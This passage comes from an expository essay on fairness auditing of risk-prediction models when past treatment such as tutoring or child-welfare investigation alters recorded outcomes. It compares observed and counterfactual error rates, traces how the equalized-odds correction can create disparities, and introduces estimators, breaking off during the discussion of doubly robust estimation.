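Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, sort people by both of their potential outcomes. Their example is a judge who decides whether to detain someone before trial, and the bad outcome is a new crime:

| | Would offend if released (Y0 = 1) | Would not offend if released (Y0 = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Would offend if detained (Y1 = 1)** | "Dangerous" | "Backlash" |
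| **Would not offend if detained (Y1 = 0)** | "Preventable" | "Safe" |

If treatment never harms anyone, the backlash cell is empty. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity and write it as Y1 ≤ Y0 for everyone. Data on individuals cannot confirm it, because no one's record contains both outcomes.

Without the assumption, treatment moves people in both directions. In Imai and Jiang's invented figures for one group, 250 people have a new crime on record, and 30 of them would not have committed one if the judge had released them. Another 250 have no new crime on record, and 70 of them would have committed one if released. The recorded bad outcomes now include people who were never at risk under the baseline, and the formulas need an extra term for them. Let h be the share of safe people whom treatment harms, and h1 that share among the safe people the model flagged. Then

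observed FPR = [cFPR × (1 − n) × (1 − h1) + cTPR × n × r1] / [(1 − n) × (1 − h) + n × r]

observed TPR = [cTPR × n × (1 − r1) + cFPR × (1 − n) × h1] / [n × (1 − r) + (1 − n) × h]

The need rate no longer cancels out of the true positive rate. An auditor also makes a new mistake, counting a safe pupil as a miss if the model correctly left her unflagged and a bad tutor then made her fail. Thirty such pupils in group M would lower the group's observed true positive rate from 65% to 55%.

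The assumption seems fairly safe for tutoring, unless the sessions take pupils out of lessons they need. It is more doubtful for the hotline if the recorded outcome is another call about the same family, as in Coston and colleagues' work. An investigation brings more officials into contact with a family, and any of them might make that call.

### Unequal treatment, effectiveness and need

If n, r1 and r0 were the same in both groups, the observed error rates would be distorted by the same amount in each group, so a model with equal counterfactual error rates would also have equal observed ones. There are three common ways for the distortion to differ between groups.

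Unequal treatment produces the gap between M and L, as in Coston and colleagues' classroom example, where only boys could attend tutoring. The model in that example predicts Y0 perfectly (cTPR = 1 and cFPR = 0), so the formula for the observed false positive rate reduces to n × r / [(1 − n) + n × r]. If 40% of pupils are at risk and half of the at-risk boys have a tutor, the rate is 25% for boys and zero for girls.

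A similar pattern appeared in Allegheny County's hotline data. Coston and colleagues checked whether a model of Y0 was calibrated by race, meaning that its predicted risks matched the rates of bad outcomes among both Black and white children. The model was calibrated when judged against estimates of Y0 but not when judged against recorded outcomes. They attribute the difference to screeners investigating calls about Black children more often, which reduced those children's recorded risk.

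**Unequal effectiveness.** Coston and colleagues also describe another classroom, which offers tutoring at lunchtime so that everyone can attend. The teachers assign pupils to the tutor without regard to sex, but the tutoring helps only boys. If half of the at-risk pupils of each sex attend, the observed false positive rates are again 25% for boys and zero for girls. An auditor who checked only who had been tutored would find nothing wrong, because access was equal. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022) warns that in medicine, recorded outcomes differ most from untreated outcomes for the groups that doctors treat more often or more successfully.

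**Unequal need.** The rates can also diverge when treatment is equally common and equally effective. Suppose that 40% of one group and 20% of another are at risk, and that tutors save half of the at-risk pupils in each, whether or not the model flagged them. The model's cTPR is 80% and its cFPR is 20% in both groups. For every 1,000 pupils:

| | Need rate 40% | Need rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe pupils** | 600, of whom 120 flagged | 800, of whom 160 flagged |
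| **Averted cases** | 200, of whom 160 flagged | 100, of whom 80 flagged |
| **Observed false positive rate** | 280/800 = 35% | 240/900 = 27% |

The group with greater need has more averted cases among its passing pupils, and the model correctly flagged most of them. The observed true positive rate is still 80% in both groups, because tutoring prevented the same share of failures among flagged and unflagged pupils. An auditor checking only equal opportunity, the weaker condition, would approve this model, but one checking equalized odds would reject it. This source of distortion is probably hard to avoid, since groups often differ in need and treating all at-risk pupils alike does not remove it.

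### A change of policy changes the rates

If the district started tutoring L's pupils as often as M's and in the same pattern, L's observed rates would move to 40% and 65%. The model would then pass the audit it had failed a year earlier, even though the kinds of pupils and the flags had not changed. It would also pass if the district cut M's tutoring to L's level.

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, describe the same effect in general terms. They vary the probability of treatment and hold everything else about the population fixed, including how each person would respond to treatment. They then write each group's observed error rates as functions of that probability. A new way of allocating treatment will generally change these rates, so a model that met equalized odds in its training data can violate it once people start using the model. Models are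 usually built to influence decisions, and the effect may be larger the more they do so.

One of Mishler and Dalmasso's examples uses a predictor that is pure noise. The treatment is a loan, and Y = 1 is a good outcome, owning a home. The predictor flags anyone whose value on an irrelevant random variable is at least 0.5, which is about 31% of applicants. It flags 31% of future homeowners and 31% of everyone else in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Lenders then start to favour flagged applicants in one group, multiplying their odds of approval by up to 10,000. At the top of that range, practically every flagged applicant in the group gets a loan. The example's settings then imply an observed true positive rate of about 35% and a false positive rate of about 14% for that group, while both rates remain at 31% for the other. The rates change because the flag, though still random,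 now affects who can buy a home.

### When equality on one measure implies equality on the other

So far, the model has been fair by the counterfactual measure but has looked unfair by the observed one. Wastvedt and colleagues warn that ignoring treatment could also make a model that discriminates against a group appear fair. This mistake may be more serious, because people have no reason to look further when an audit finds no problem.

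Coston and colleagues prove in their third theorem that a model that satisfies observed equalized odds also satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if and only if a certain balance condition holds. They prove matching theorems for equal base rates and equal predictive values.

The proof starts by splitting everyone with recorded outcome y into treated people, for whom Y1 = y, and untreated people, for whom Y0 = y. This makes the observed flagging rate in group a the sum of two parts:

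P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Ba + ca × ua

- Ba is the treated part. It is the share of the group's people with recorded outcome y who had treatment and a flag.
- ca is the counterfactual rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y0 = y, A = a). For y = 1 it is the group's cTPR, and for y = 0 its cFPR.
- ua is a weight that turns the counterfactual rate into the untreated part. It equals P(T = 0 | Ŷ = 1, Y0 = y, A = a) × P(Y0 = y | A = a) / P(Y = y | A = a).

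In the tutoring district, no tutored pupil fails, so the treated part is zero for y = 1. The weight is 0.8125 for M and 0.969 for L. Multiplying each weight by the common cTPR of 80% gives observed true positive rates of 65% for M and 77.5% for L.

Now write B, c and u for the same quantities in the whole population. Observed equalized odds requires each group's observed rate to match the overall one:

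Ba + ca × ua = B + c × u

The balance condition, after some rearranging, is

Ba + c × ua = B + c × u

The two equations are the same except that the first uses the group's own counterfactual rate, ca, and the second uses the overall counterfactual rate, c. Subtracting one from the other gives (ca − c) × ua = 0, so ca must equal c as long as the weight ua isn't zero. Conversely, if ca equals c, the two equations are identical.

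The weight is zero if every flagged person in the group with Y0 = y had treatment. This happens for at-risk pupils in the district that tutors all of its flagged pupils. Their observed true positive rate is then zero whatever the cTPR is, and no comparison of observed rates can reveal a difference. (Coston and colleagues' formal statement assumes that both recorded outcomes occur in each group. Their discussion afterwards gives the assumption for Y0 instead, which the last step also needs.)

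The theorem holds even if treatment harms some people, or if the records omit something that influenced who was treated. It also holds within any subset of people defined by recorded features, so comparing only pupils from the same school, or with the same past marks, doesn't remove the problem.

### What the independence conditions demand

The balance condition is hard to interpret directly, so Coston and colleagues give a set of simpler conditions that guarantee it. All of them together are sufficient:

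| Condition | What it demands of the tutoring district | Does the example meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Y independent of A | The same share of each group fails on record | No: 16% of M and 32% of L |
| Y0 independent of A | The same share of each group would fail without tutors | Yes: 40% of each |
| T independent of A, given Ŷ and Y0 | Pupils with the same flag and the same untutored outcome are equally likely to have a tutor in either group | No: tutors reached 67.5% of M's flagged at-risk pupils and 22.5% of L's |
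| Y1, Ŷ and T jointly independent of A | Results with a tutor, flags and tutoring occur in the same combinations, equally often, in both groups | No: tutoring was more common in M |

The last condition is especially demanding because it requires demographic parity, meaning the model flags the same share of each group. It also requires treatment to be equally common and results under treatment to be equally good in both groups, so it fails when the lunchtime tutor helps only boys.

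Child protection probably does not treat people with equal need equally. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 200,000 allegations of maltreatment and found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. The disparity was concentrated in cases where that potential existed. Treatment can prevent maltreatment in these at-risk cases, so a disparity there directly affects r.

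This evidence doesn't match the condition exactly. The treatment is foster care, and call screeners accounted for at most 19% of the disparity, while investigators accounted for the rest. Baron and colleagues also didn't require the children they compared to have the same flag from a model, only the same potential for maltreatment. In principle, race might give no further information about these children's treatment once the flag is known. Coston and colleagues think this unlikely, because developers typically train models to predict the outcome, not who will receive treatment.

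### How much the theorem proves

As the short proof suggests, the balance condition is close to an accounting identity. When the observed rates are equal, the condition holds exactly when the counterfactual rates are also equal. Testing it requires knowing the distribution of Y0, which would already be enough to calculate the counterfactual rates directly. The practical argument therefore depends on the independence conditions and how rarely they are likely to hold.

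That argument has a gap, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. All four can fail while the distortions cancel. For example, two groups might have need rates of 40% and 20%, with tutoring that always works and reaches a quarter of the at-risk pupils in the needier group and two thirds in the other, without favoring flagged pupils. Per 1,000 pupils, the needier group then has 100 averted cases and 600 safe pupils, and the other has about 133 averted cases and 800 safe pupils. The ratio of averted cases to safe pupils is one to six in both groups, so a model with a cTPR of 80% and a cFPR of 20% in each group also has the same observed rates in each, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 28.6%. The model therefore satisfies both observed and counterfactual equalized odds even though every independence condition fails.

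Coston and colleagues acknowledge that such cancellation is possible but see no reason to expect it, and they seem right. In this example, the district would have to tutor the less needy group at well over twice the rate of the needier group, and at exactly the rate that would offset the difference in need. If the district happened to do this one year, it would lose the equality as soon as its budget changed.

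Exact equality is also a strict standard, since a gap of half a percentage point would hardly matter to a school. The theorem doesn't show how large a violation will be. If treatment is rare or weak, r is close to zero in every group, so observed and counterfactual error rates are nearly equal even if every independence condition fails.

### The size and direction of the gap

Under the no-harm assumption, a group's at-risk people consist of those with bad recorded outcomes and the averted cases. If f is the share of averted cases that the model flagged, then

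cTPR = (1 − r) × observed TPR + r × f

When two groups have the same observed true positive rate, any difference between their counterfactual rates must therefore come from r or from f.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an exact size for the gap in a simplified case. They study recorded labels that are wrong more often for one group than for another, such as diagnoses that are less reliable for women. They assume that once the recorded label is known, the flag carries no further information about the true one. For tutoring, this means that the model flags averted cases exactly as often as it flags other pupils who pass, so f equals the observed false positive rate. If observed equalized odds holds, the gap is then

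difference in cTPR = (observed TPR − observed FPR) × difference in r

ignoring signs. The counterfactual false positive rates stay equal, because under this assumption removing the averted cases from the passing pupils doesn't change the share that the model flagged. Unequal need would do no damage either. The formula also implies that a model that predicts recorded outcomes better will have a larger gap, for a given difference in r.

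Mishler and colleagues make the same assumption in a tutoring example. Their model flags 80% of the students who fail on record and 10% of those who pass, in both a minority and a majority group. Tutors had already tutored 60% of the at-risk students in the minority group and 40% of those in the majority group. If tutoring has no effect, Y and Y0 are the same, so the counterfactual true positive rates (cTPRs) are also equal. Any positive effect makes the rates unequal, and the difference grows as tutoring becomes more effective. If tutoring always works, their settings imply a cTPR of 38% for the minority group and 52% for the majority group.

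In that example the group with more past treatment ends up with the lower cTPR, but this depends on whether the model recognizes averted cases. Suppose two groups share an observed true positive rate of 70% and an observed false positive rate of 30%, and treatment saved half of the at-risk people in one and a fifth in the other:

| Share of averted cases flagged | cTPR, half saved | cTPR, a fifth saved |
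|---|---|---|
| **30% (Wang and colleagues' assumption)** | 50% | 62% |
| **90%** | 80% | 74% |

The first row applies to a model trained on recorded outcomes that has learned the pattern of past treatment and so gives low scores to the kind of pupil tutors usually save. The second applies to a model trained to predict Y0. Coston and colleagues started from a model of the second kind in their simulation of the correction, which disadvantaged the group with less past treatment.

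## What the correction does to counterfactual error rates

The tutoring district's model flags 80% of at-risk pupils and 20% of safe pupils in both groups, so its counterfactual error rates are equal. Its error rates look worse for group M when measured against recorded outcomes, so the district applies the equalized-odds correction. The correction leaves M's flags unchanged and randomly changes some of L's. Each flagged pupil in L keeps the flag with probability 0.764, and each unflagged pupil in L gains one with probability 0.257.

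### The district after the correction

The flips ignore whether a pupil is at risk or safe, because the method has no way of telling. Group L's counterfactual rates therefore become

cTPR = 0.764 × 0.80 + 0.257 × 0.20 = 66%

cFPR = 0.764 × 0.20 + 0.257 × 0.80 = 36%

Group M stays at 80% and 20%. The correction has made the observed rates equal and the counterfactual rates unequal. These are the average counts for L:

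| Group L | Pupils | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At risk, failed** | 320 | 248 | 208 |
| **At risk, saved by a tutor** | 80 | 72 | 57 |
| **Safe** | 600 | 120 | 215 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 440 | 480 |

About 75 at-risk pupils lose their flags and about 20 others gain one, so 55 fewer are flagged. The district's figures show only the 40 who failed. The other 15 had tutors last year and passed, so their flags are recorded as errors and removing them looks like an improvement.

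Suppose that next year the district gives a tutor to every flagged pupil and to nobody else, and that tutoring still always works. With the original flags, 80 pupils would fail in each group. With the corrected flags, 80 would fail in M and 135 in L, even though the district would need 40 more tutors. Group L would do worse than with the original flags but still better than last year, when 320 of its pupils failed, because far more of its pupils would get tutors.

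Equal opportunity, which removes some of L's flags and adds none, would help only a little. L's cFPR would fall to 17%, but its cTPR would also fall, to 67%, and about 52 fewer at-risk pupils would be flagged.

### Why the flips break the equality

Group M's observed error rates are high because its passing pupils include 240 averted cases, which the method counts as mistakes by the model. Random flips can't make a model more accurate, so the method can match the groups only by making L's predictions worse. It flips some of them at random until L's observed error rates are as high as M's.

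A different choice of flips would not have avoided this. With keep and gain probabilities k and g, any rate p in a group becomes

new rate = g + (k − g) × p

This holds for both observed and counterfactual rates. M and L start with the same cTPR and the same cFPR. Because cTPR and cFPR differ, the groups can stay equal on both only if they share the same k and g. But sharing k and g only multiplies the gap between their observed rates by k − g. To close that gap completely, k must equal g, which means that initially flagged and unflagged pupils are equally likely to end up with a flag, so the final flag gives no information about who will fail.

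So if a model has equal counterfactual error rates but unequal observed ones, flipping flags to equalize the observed rates must make the counterfactual rates unequal, unless the flips make the flags useless. This result is more definite than the theorem of Coston and colleagues, which allows for cases where the effects happen to cancel. But it applies only to flipping flags, and a district that has the scores could also move its thresholds.

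How much damage the flips do depends heavily on how well the tutoring worked. Here is group L after the correction if tutors had saved only some of the at-risk pupils they taught, with everything else unchanged:

| Share of tutored at-risk pupils saved | L's cTPR | L's cFPR | Fewer at-risk pupils flagged | More safe pupils flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 79% | 24% | 4 | 21 |
| **50%** | 77% | 28% | 14 | 49 |
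| **100%** | 66% | 36% | 55 | 95 |

When tutoring is weak, few at-risk pupils lose their flags because of the correction, and most of the harm comes from false alarms. Real programmes are probably closer to the first row than the last.

### Coston and colleagues' simulation

Coston and colleagues tested the correction on 100,000 simulated people, for whom they knew both potential outcomes. Each person had one feature, drawn from a normal distribution, and was assigned to one of two groups by a coin toss. Risk without treatment depended only on the feature, so it had the same distribution in both groups, with an average of 40%. Treatment cut each person's risk by 90%. People at higher risk were more likely to receive it, but at every level of risk, one group was also more likely to receive it than the other. As a result, 71% of that group and 40% of the other were treated. Only 17% of people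 had a bad outcome on record.

The model they corrected was a logistic regression that predicted Y0. It produced scores rather than flags, so they needed error rates that work for scores. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, had supplied these. The generalized false positive rate is the average score among people with a good outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people with a bad outcome:

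generalized FPR = E[R given Y = 0]

generalized FNR = E[1 − R given Y = 1]

If every score is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary rates. Putting Y0 in place of Y gives the counterfactual versions.

Pleiss and colleagues also adapted Hardt, Price and Srebro's flips to scores. Their version sometimes replaces a score with one minus that score, so a 0.9 becomes a 0.1. Each group has one probability of this happening to scores of at least 0.5 and another for lower scores, and the software picks the probabilities that make the generalized rates match at the least cost in errors. Applied to the simulated records, it gave these results:

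| | FNR against Y0 | FPR against Y0 | FNR against Y | FPR against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: more-treated group** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| **Before: less-treated group** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| **After: more-treated group** | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| **After: less-treated group** | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The observed error rates were almost equal before the correction. Removing a two-point gap in one of them created gaps of six and four points in the counterfactual rates, both disadvantaging the less-treated group. Coston and colleagues conclude that the correction compounded existing discrimination in who had been treated.

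The rates are easier to read as average scores. Before the correction, at-risk people in both groups had an average score of 0.50, and safe people had an average of 0.33. After the correction, these averages were 0.42 and 0.30 in the more-treated group. In the less-treated group they were 0.36 and 0.34, so on average the score barely separated at-risk people from safe people.

An appendix repeats the experiment with a weaker treatment and with a smaller bias in who received it. (The 56% below follows from the simulation's settings.)

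| Treatment cuts risk by | Treated in each group | FNR against Y0, after | FPR against Y0, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 71% and 40% | 0.58 and 0.64 | 0.30 and 0.34 |
| **90%** | 56% and 40% | 0.61 and 0.64 | 0.30 and 0.33 |
| **70%** | 71% and 40% | 0.64 and 0.65 | 0.30 and 0.31 |
| **70%** | 56% and 40% | 0.64 and 0.65 | 0.29 and 0.30 |

With the weaker treatment, the gap between the groups nearly vanishes, but the false negative rate rises from about 0.50 to about 0.65 in both. Replacing every score above 0.5 with its opposite, in both groups, would give about 0.66 and 0.29, so the method seems to have done nearly that, possibly because treatment kept the recorded risk below 50% at every score, which made high scores look wrong more often than right. Whatever the reason, the groups ended up level because the correction made the scores less accurate by about the same amount in both.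 The simulation is good evidence that the correction can create a counterfactual gap, but it doesn't reliably show how the gap shrinks as treatment gets weaker, because the overall accuracy of the scores changes at the same time.

Reweighing, a fairness method that adjusts the training data before model fitting, also had problems on the same simulated data. It gives some people's records more weight than others' so that bad outcomes are equally common in each group. Coston and colleagues applied it to recorded outcomes. The groups had the same rate of bad outcomes without treatment (Y0), but the more-treated group had a lower recorded rate, and this difference grew with the bias in treatment. Reweighing removed the recorded difference but created one in Y0. It gave more weight to the more-treated group's recorded bad outcomes to make up for those that treatment had prevented, which exaggerated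 that group's need.

### A model that follows the records

In Mishler and colleagues' tutoring example, the group with more past treatment ends up with worse counterfactual error rates. The minority group makes up 30% of students and has a need rate of 40%, compared with 20% for the majority. Among students who would have passed without a tutor, 30% of those in the minority and 20% of those in the majority have one. Tutoring never causes anyone to fail.

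They did not run the correction, but assumed a model that already satisfies observed equalized odds. Write o for the share of at-risk students who had tutors (the "opportunity rate", 60% in the minority and 40% in the majority) and s for the strength of the tutoring, which is the chance that a tutor saves an at-risk student. A share o × s of at-risk students then passed on record. The model flags 10% of these students and 80% of the other at-risk students, so

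cTPR = 0.8 × (1 − o × s) + 0.1 × o × s = 0.8 − 0.7 × o × s

At full strength, this gives 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 38% in the minority and 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 52% in the majority.

Suppose the district gives tutors to exactly the students the model flags. The share of at-risk students with a tutor is then the cTPR. For the minority, which has the greater need, this share falls below the old 60% once the strength of tutoring passes 0.48, which Mishler and colleagues round to 0.5. For the majority, it never falls below the old 40%. If tutoring is fully effective, the share drops from 60% to 38% for the minority and rises from 40% to 52% for the majority.

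Part of that drop occurs because the tutoring programme shrinks. Under the simulation's settings, a district with 1,000 students tutored about 294 of them before adopting the model and would tutor 192 afterward, because the model flags so few who would have passed anyway. A district that kept all its tutors and lowered the model's threshold could reach more at-risk students in both groups. The gap between the groups arises instead because the model gives low scores to the kind of student who used to pass only because of tutoring.

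### Which group loses

The correction leaves the less-treated group worse off in the tutoring district and in Coston and colleagues' simulation, but the more-treated group worse off in Mishler and colleagues' example. Which group is worse off depends on how often the model flags averted cases compared with how often it flags people whose bad outcomes are on record.

Take two groups with the same observed true positive rate, and let f be the share of averted cases that the model flags, assumed equal in both. If treatment never harms anyone, then

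cTPR of the more-treated group − cTPR of the less-treated group = (f − observed TPR) × difference in r

where r is still the share of at-risk people whom treatment saved, and "more-treated" means the group where r is higher. If f is above the observed true positive rate, the less-treated group has more of its at-risk people missed. If f is below it, the more-treated group does. In Mishler and colleagues' example, f is 10% and the observed rate is 80%, so at full strength the difference is −0.7 × 0.2, or 14 points against the minority. In the tutoring district, the corrected model flags 90% of averted cases in M and 71% in L. Both are above the shared observed rate of 65%, and M has three times as many averted cases to benefit from this, so L loses.

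False alarms follow a similar rule. When the model flags averted cases more often than it flags people with good outcomes on record, the averted cases raise a heavily treated group's observed false positive rate above its counterfactual rate. Equalizing the observed rates then leaves the less-treated group with more missed cases and more false alarms, as in Coston and colleagues' results. In Mishler and colleagues' example, the model flags 10% of each kind of people, so the counterfactual false positive rates stay equal and the groups differ only in missed cases.

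An auditor can't measure f directly, because nobody knows which treated people are averted cases, but can get a hint from how the model was trained. A model trained on recorded outcomes tends to score averted cases low, so the correction is likely to leave the more-treated group worse off. This may be the more common case, since Coston and colleagues note that developers train most risk tools on historical outcomes, which depend on past decisions. A model of Y0 tends to score averted cases high. Coston and colleagues trained a model on untreated outcomes and then corrected it against treated ones. A district could easily do the same by accident, for example by training its model on records from before the tutoring began and auditing it on later records.

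The harm to a group that loses from the correction also depends on the setting. Flagging a pupil unnecessarily wastes some of a tutor's time, while flagging a family unnecessarily may bring an investigator to their home. Past treatment isn't a reliable sign of privilege either, since the more-treated group was simply favoured in one simulation but had greater need in the other.

### When outcomes are missing instead of altered

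Earlier work had found a similar failure under selective labels, where past decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, use "residual unfairness" for the inequality that remains in the whole population after a correction has equalized error rates among the people whose outcomes were recorded.

Suppose a lender used to approve applicants from one group across a wide range of credit scores but required high scores from the other. The lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved. In the second group, the recorded repayers therefore have higher scores, on average, than everyone who would have repaid. A correction that lets the same share of recorded repayers qualify in each group will set the second group's threshold too high. When the lender applies the corrected thresholds to all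 applicants, it will reject a larger share of the people who would have repaid in the second group than in the first.

Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt" and prove that, under this condition, the corrected model disadvantages the group that the past policy treated more harshly. The strongest form of the condition is hard to meet because it requires the lender to have approved the favoured group's weaker borrowers more readily than its stronger ones. A lender who wants to be repaid will favour high scores in both groups. Kallus and Zhou therefore prove a second version, in which the lender does this but is more selective with one group over a range of thresholds. In their simulated loan data, this version applied to every corrected model that approved between 58% and 95% of recorded repayers.

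The researchers also studied real data from the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme. They trained a model on police stops to predict whether a search would find a weapon, then corrected it so that, among the people stopped, it targeted the same share of innocent people in each racial group. They then reweighted the stops to match each precinct's population by race, to estimate what would happen if the police applied the model to the whole city.

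| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Corrected for equal opportunity | Corrected for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Among people stopped, every group** | 11% | 14% |
| **Citywide: white** | 11% | 15% |
| **Citywide: Black** | 14% | 17% |
| **Citywide: Black Hispanic** | 15% | 19% |
| **Citywide: white Hispanic** | 20% | 22% |
| **Citywide: other** | 16% | 17% |

Under both corrections, innocent white people had the lowest error rate citywide, though the gap was small in some comparisons. The citywide figures depend on the strong assumption that, within a precinct and racial group, people the police stopped resemble everyone else in the model's other inputs. Those inputs include the officer's reasons for suspicion, which exist only because an officer chose to stop someone, so the exact percentages deserve little trust.

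The mechanism also differs from the one in the tutoring district, because a search reveals whether someone has a weapon, whereas a tutor changes whether a pupil passes. When outcomes are missing, an auditor has correct outcomes for an unrepresentative sample. When treatment changes outcomes, the auditor has an outcome for everyone, but for treated people it may not be the one they would have had without treatment. In both cases the correction equalizes error rates calculated from records that past decisions shaped. Kallus and Zhou can tell which group loses by looking at how past decision-makers screened people. That isn't enough when treatment changes outcomes, because the result also depends on how the model scores cases where treatment prevented a bad outcome.

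### Evidence from real records

For treated outcomes, all the demonstrations use synthetic data. Coston and colleagues had more than 30,000 real hotline calls from Allegheny County, but did not run the correction on them because base rates and error rates in those data were already balanced by race. That choice makes sense, since the correction would have had little to equalize. But an agency checking error rates in this dataset, the only real one where they could have shown the harm, would also have had little reason to apply the correction.

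No later study seems to apply the correction to real treated outcomes and then check the counterfactual rates. Wastvedt and colleagues estimated counterfactual error rates for a COVID-19 risk model that a health system in the American Midwest had used. They found differences mainly between older and younger patients, but they did not correct the model.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to build a model that predicts who will complete their programme, then tested six ways of adjusting its output for fairness. The six did not include Hardt and colleagues' flips, though some could aim at equalized odds. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. McConvey and colleagues measured these errors against recorded outcomes. Some of those outcomes reflect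 help that students received, because the college had run early-warning tools and support programmes for years, but it had no records of who had received that help. Nobody can tell from these data whether an adjustment made the counterfactual error rates more or less equal.

Better records would allow an estimate of the counterfactual error rates, although Y0, the outcome without treatment, would still be missing for every treated person. A randomized trial would be a more direct test. If a district assigned tutors by lottery, the outcomes of the pupils who lost would show how each group does without tutoring. A researcher could correct the model using everyone's recorded outcomes, then measure its error rates on those pupils alone.

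## Estimating counterfactual error rates from records

Most agencies don't assign help by lottery. They have only records of past decisions, made by people who had reasons for helping one person and not another. An auditor can still estimate error rates against Y0 from these records if those reasons meet certain conditions.

### What has to be true of the records

Coston and colleagues rely on three assumptions that are standard in causal inference. Any of them could fail at a child-welfare hotline.

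Consistency means that an untreated person's recorded outcome is their Y0, whatever happened to anyone else. Coston and colleagues gave all children in a family the same treatment status, which addresses effects between siblings. But if the parents live apart, an investigation of the mother's home could prompt a call about the father's. The assumption also fails if "no investigation" covers different things. For example, some screened-out families may get a referral to a food bank while others get nothing, so Y0 would not mean the same thing for both groups.

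Exchangeability means that Y0 is independent of T, given the recorded features X. Among families with identical records, those the county investigated would, without an investigation, have had the bad outcome as often as those it didn't investigate. The data can't confirm this, because nobody saw what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for the hotline, where the records contain most of what call screeners use. The assumption fails if a screener hears something the record leaves out, such as fear in the caller's voice, and opens an investigation because of it. Investigated families are then at higher risk than uninvestigated families with the same records, so estimates of Y0 are too low.

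Positivity means that every kind of case had some chance of the baseline decision, so P(T = 1 | X) is below 1. If screeners investigate every report of a broken bone in a baby, there are no uninvestigated cases of that kind to learn from. Coston and colleagues suggest removing such cases, since a screener who already knows what to do doesn't need a risk score. The error rates then apply only to the remaining cases. An agency can also violate positivity by following its model too closely. For example, a district that tutors every flagged pupil has no untutored flagged pupils for comparison.

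When all three hold, risk without treatment can be written in terms of recorded quantities:

P(Y0 = 1 | X) = P(Y0 = 1 | X, T = 0) = P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0)

The first step uses exchangeability and the second uses consistency. Positivity ensures there are untreated people with features X, so the last expression is defined.

### Why untreated people alone give the wrong answer

Dropping everyone who was treated and computing ordinary error rates for the rest gives correct counterfactual error rates for untreated people, who may differ from everyone else. The rates are correct for this group because their recorded outcomes are their Y0. Coston and colleagues describe this method as the standard way to evaluate a model of risk without treatment.

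The tutoring district shows how far off the shortcut can be. Suppose that teachers could not tell at-risk pupils from safe ones with the same flag, so they tutored both at the same rate. Exchangeability then holds given the flag, and the district's records look like this:

| | Pupils | Tutored | Not tutored | Not tutored and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M, flagged** | 440 | 297 | 143 | 104 |
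| **M, not flagged** | 560 | 168 | 392 | 56 |
| **L, flagged** | 440 | 99 | 341 | 248 |
| **L, not flagged** | 560 | 56 | 504 | 72 |

Among untutored pupils, the true positive rate is 104/160, or 65%, in M and 248/320, or 77.5%, in L. The false positive rates are 39/375, or 10%, in M and 93/525, or 18%, in L. In both groups, the correct counterfactual rates are 80% for true positives and 20% for false positives. Teachers tutored flagged pupils more often than unflagged ones, so the untutored sample contains too few true positives and too few false positives, and both rates come out too low. The error is larger in M because M had more tutoring. An auditor who used only untutored pupils would therefore find a gap between the groups that doesn't exist.

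The hotline has a similar problem. Coston and colleagues point out that screeners are more likely to investigate when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse. Those cases also come with more information, so a model may separate high from low risk better among them than among screened-out calls.

The remedy is to apply the failure rate of the untutored pupils in each row to the whole row. Of M's 143 untutored flagged pupils, 104 failed, so about 440 × 104/143 = 320 of all its flagged pupils would have failed without tutors. The same calculation for M's unflagged pupils gives 560 × 56/392 = 80. The estimated counterfactual true positive rate is therefore 320/(320 + 80), or 80%, which matches the true rate. The rows for L give the same numbers.

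### Three estimators

There are three ways to do this calculation. They agree when the records are simple and can disagree when they aren't.

In a hypothetical stratum of 100 pupils with identical records, the district tutored 60, and 20 of the other 40 failed. The first method uses a model of outcomes. Half of the untutored pupils failed, so each of the 100 has an estimated risk of 50%, which implies that 50 would have failed without tutors. The second method, inverse weighting, uses a model of treatment. Since 40% of the pupils went untutored, each untutored pupil counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, and the 20 who failed represent 20 × 2.5 = 50 pupils.

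Real records can rarely be divided into strata large enough for counting. With more than 1,000 features per call, as in Allegheny County, almost every family would be alone in its stratum. Auditors therefore use statistical models instead. Let m be the outcome model's estimate of a person's risk without treatment, P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0), and let e be the treatment model's estimate of the person's chance of treatment, P(T = 1 | X). Either model may be wrong, and the auditor usually can't tell.

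The third method is the doubly robust estimator, which Coston and colleagues recommend. It starts from the outcome model's estimate for everyone and uses the weighted untreated people to correct it. For each person, compute

z = m + (1 − T)/(1 − e) × (Y − m)

For a treated person the second term vanishes, so z is just m. For an untreated person, the second term is the outcome model's error, scaled up to represent similar people who had treatment. The two error rates are then

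counterfactual TPR = sum of Ŷ × z / sum of z

counterfactual FPR = sum of Ŷ × (1 − z) / sum of (1 − z)

The sums run over everyone in the group, treated or not. A single z can be below 0 or above 1. In the stratum above, an untutored pupil who failed has z = 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, and one who passed has z = −0.75. Each of the 60 tutored pupils has z = 0.5. The total is 35 − 15 + 30 = 50, the same as before.

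The advantage appears when a model is wrong. These are the estimates of how many of the 100 pupils would have failed, when the correct inputs are a 50% risk and a 60% chance of tutoring:

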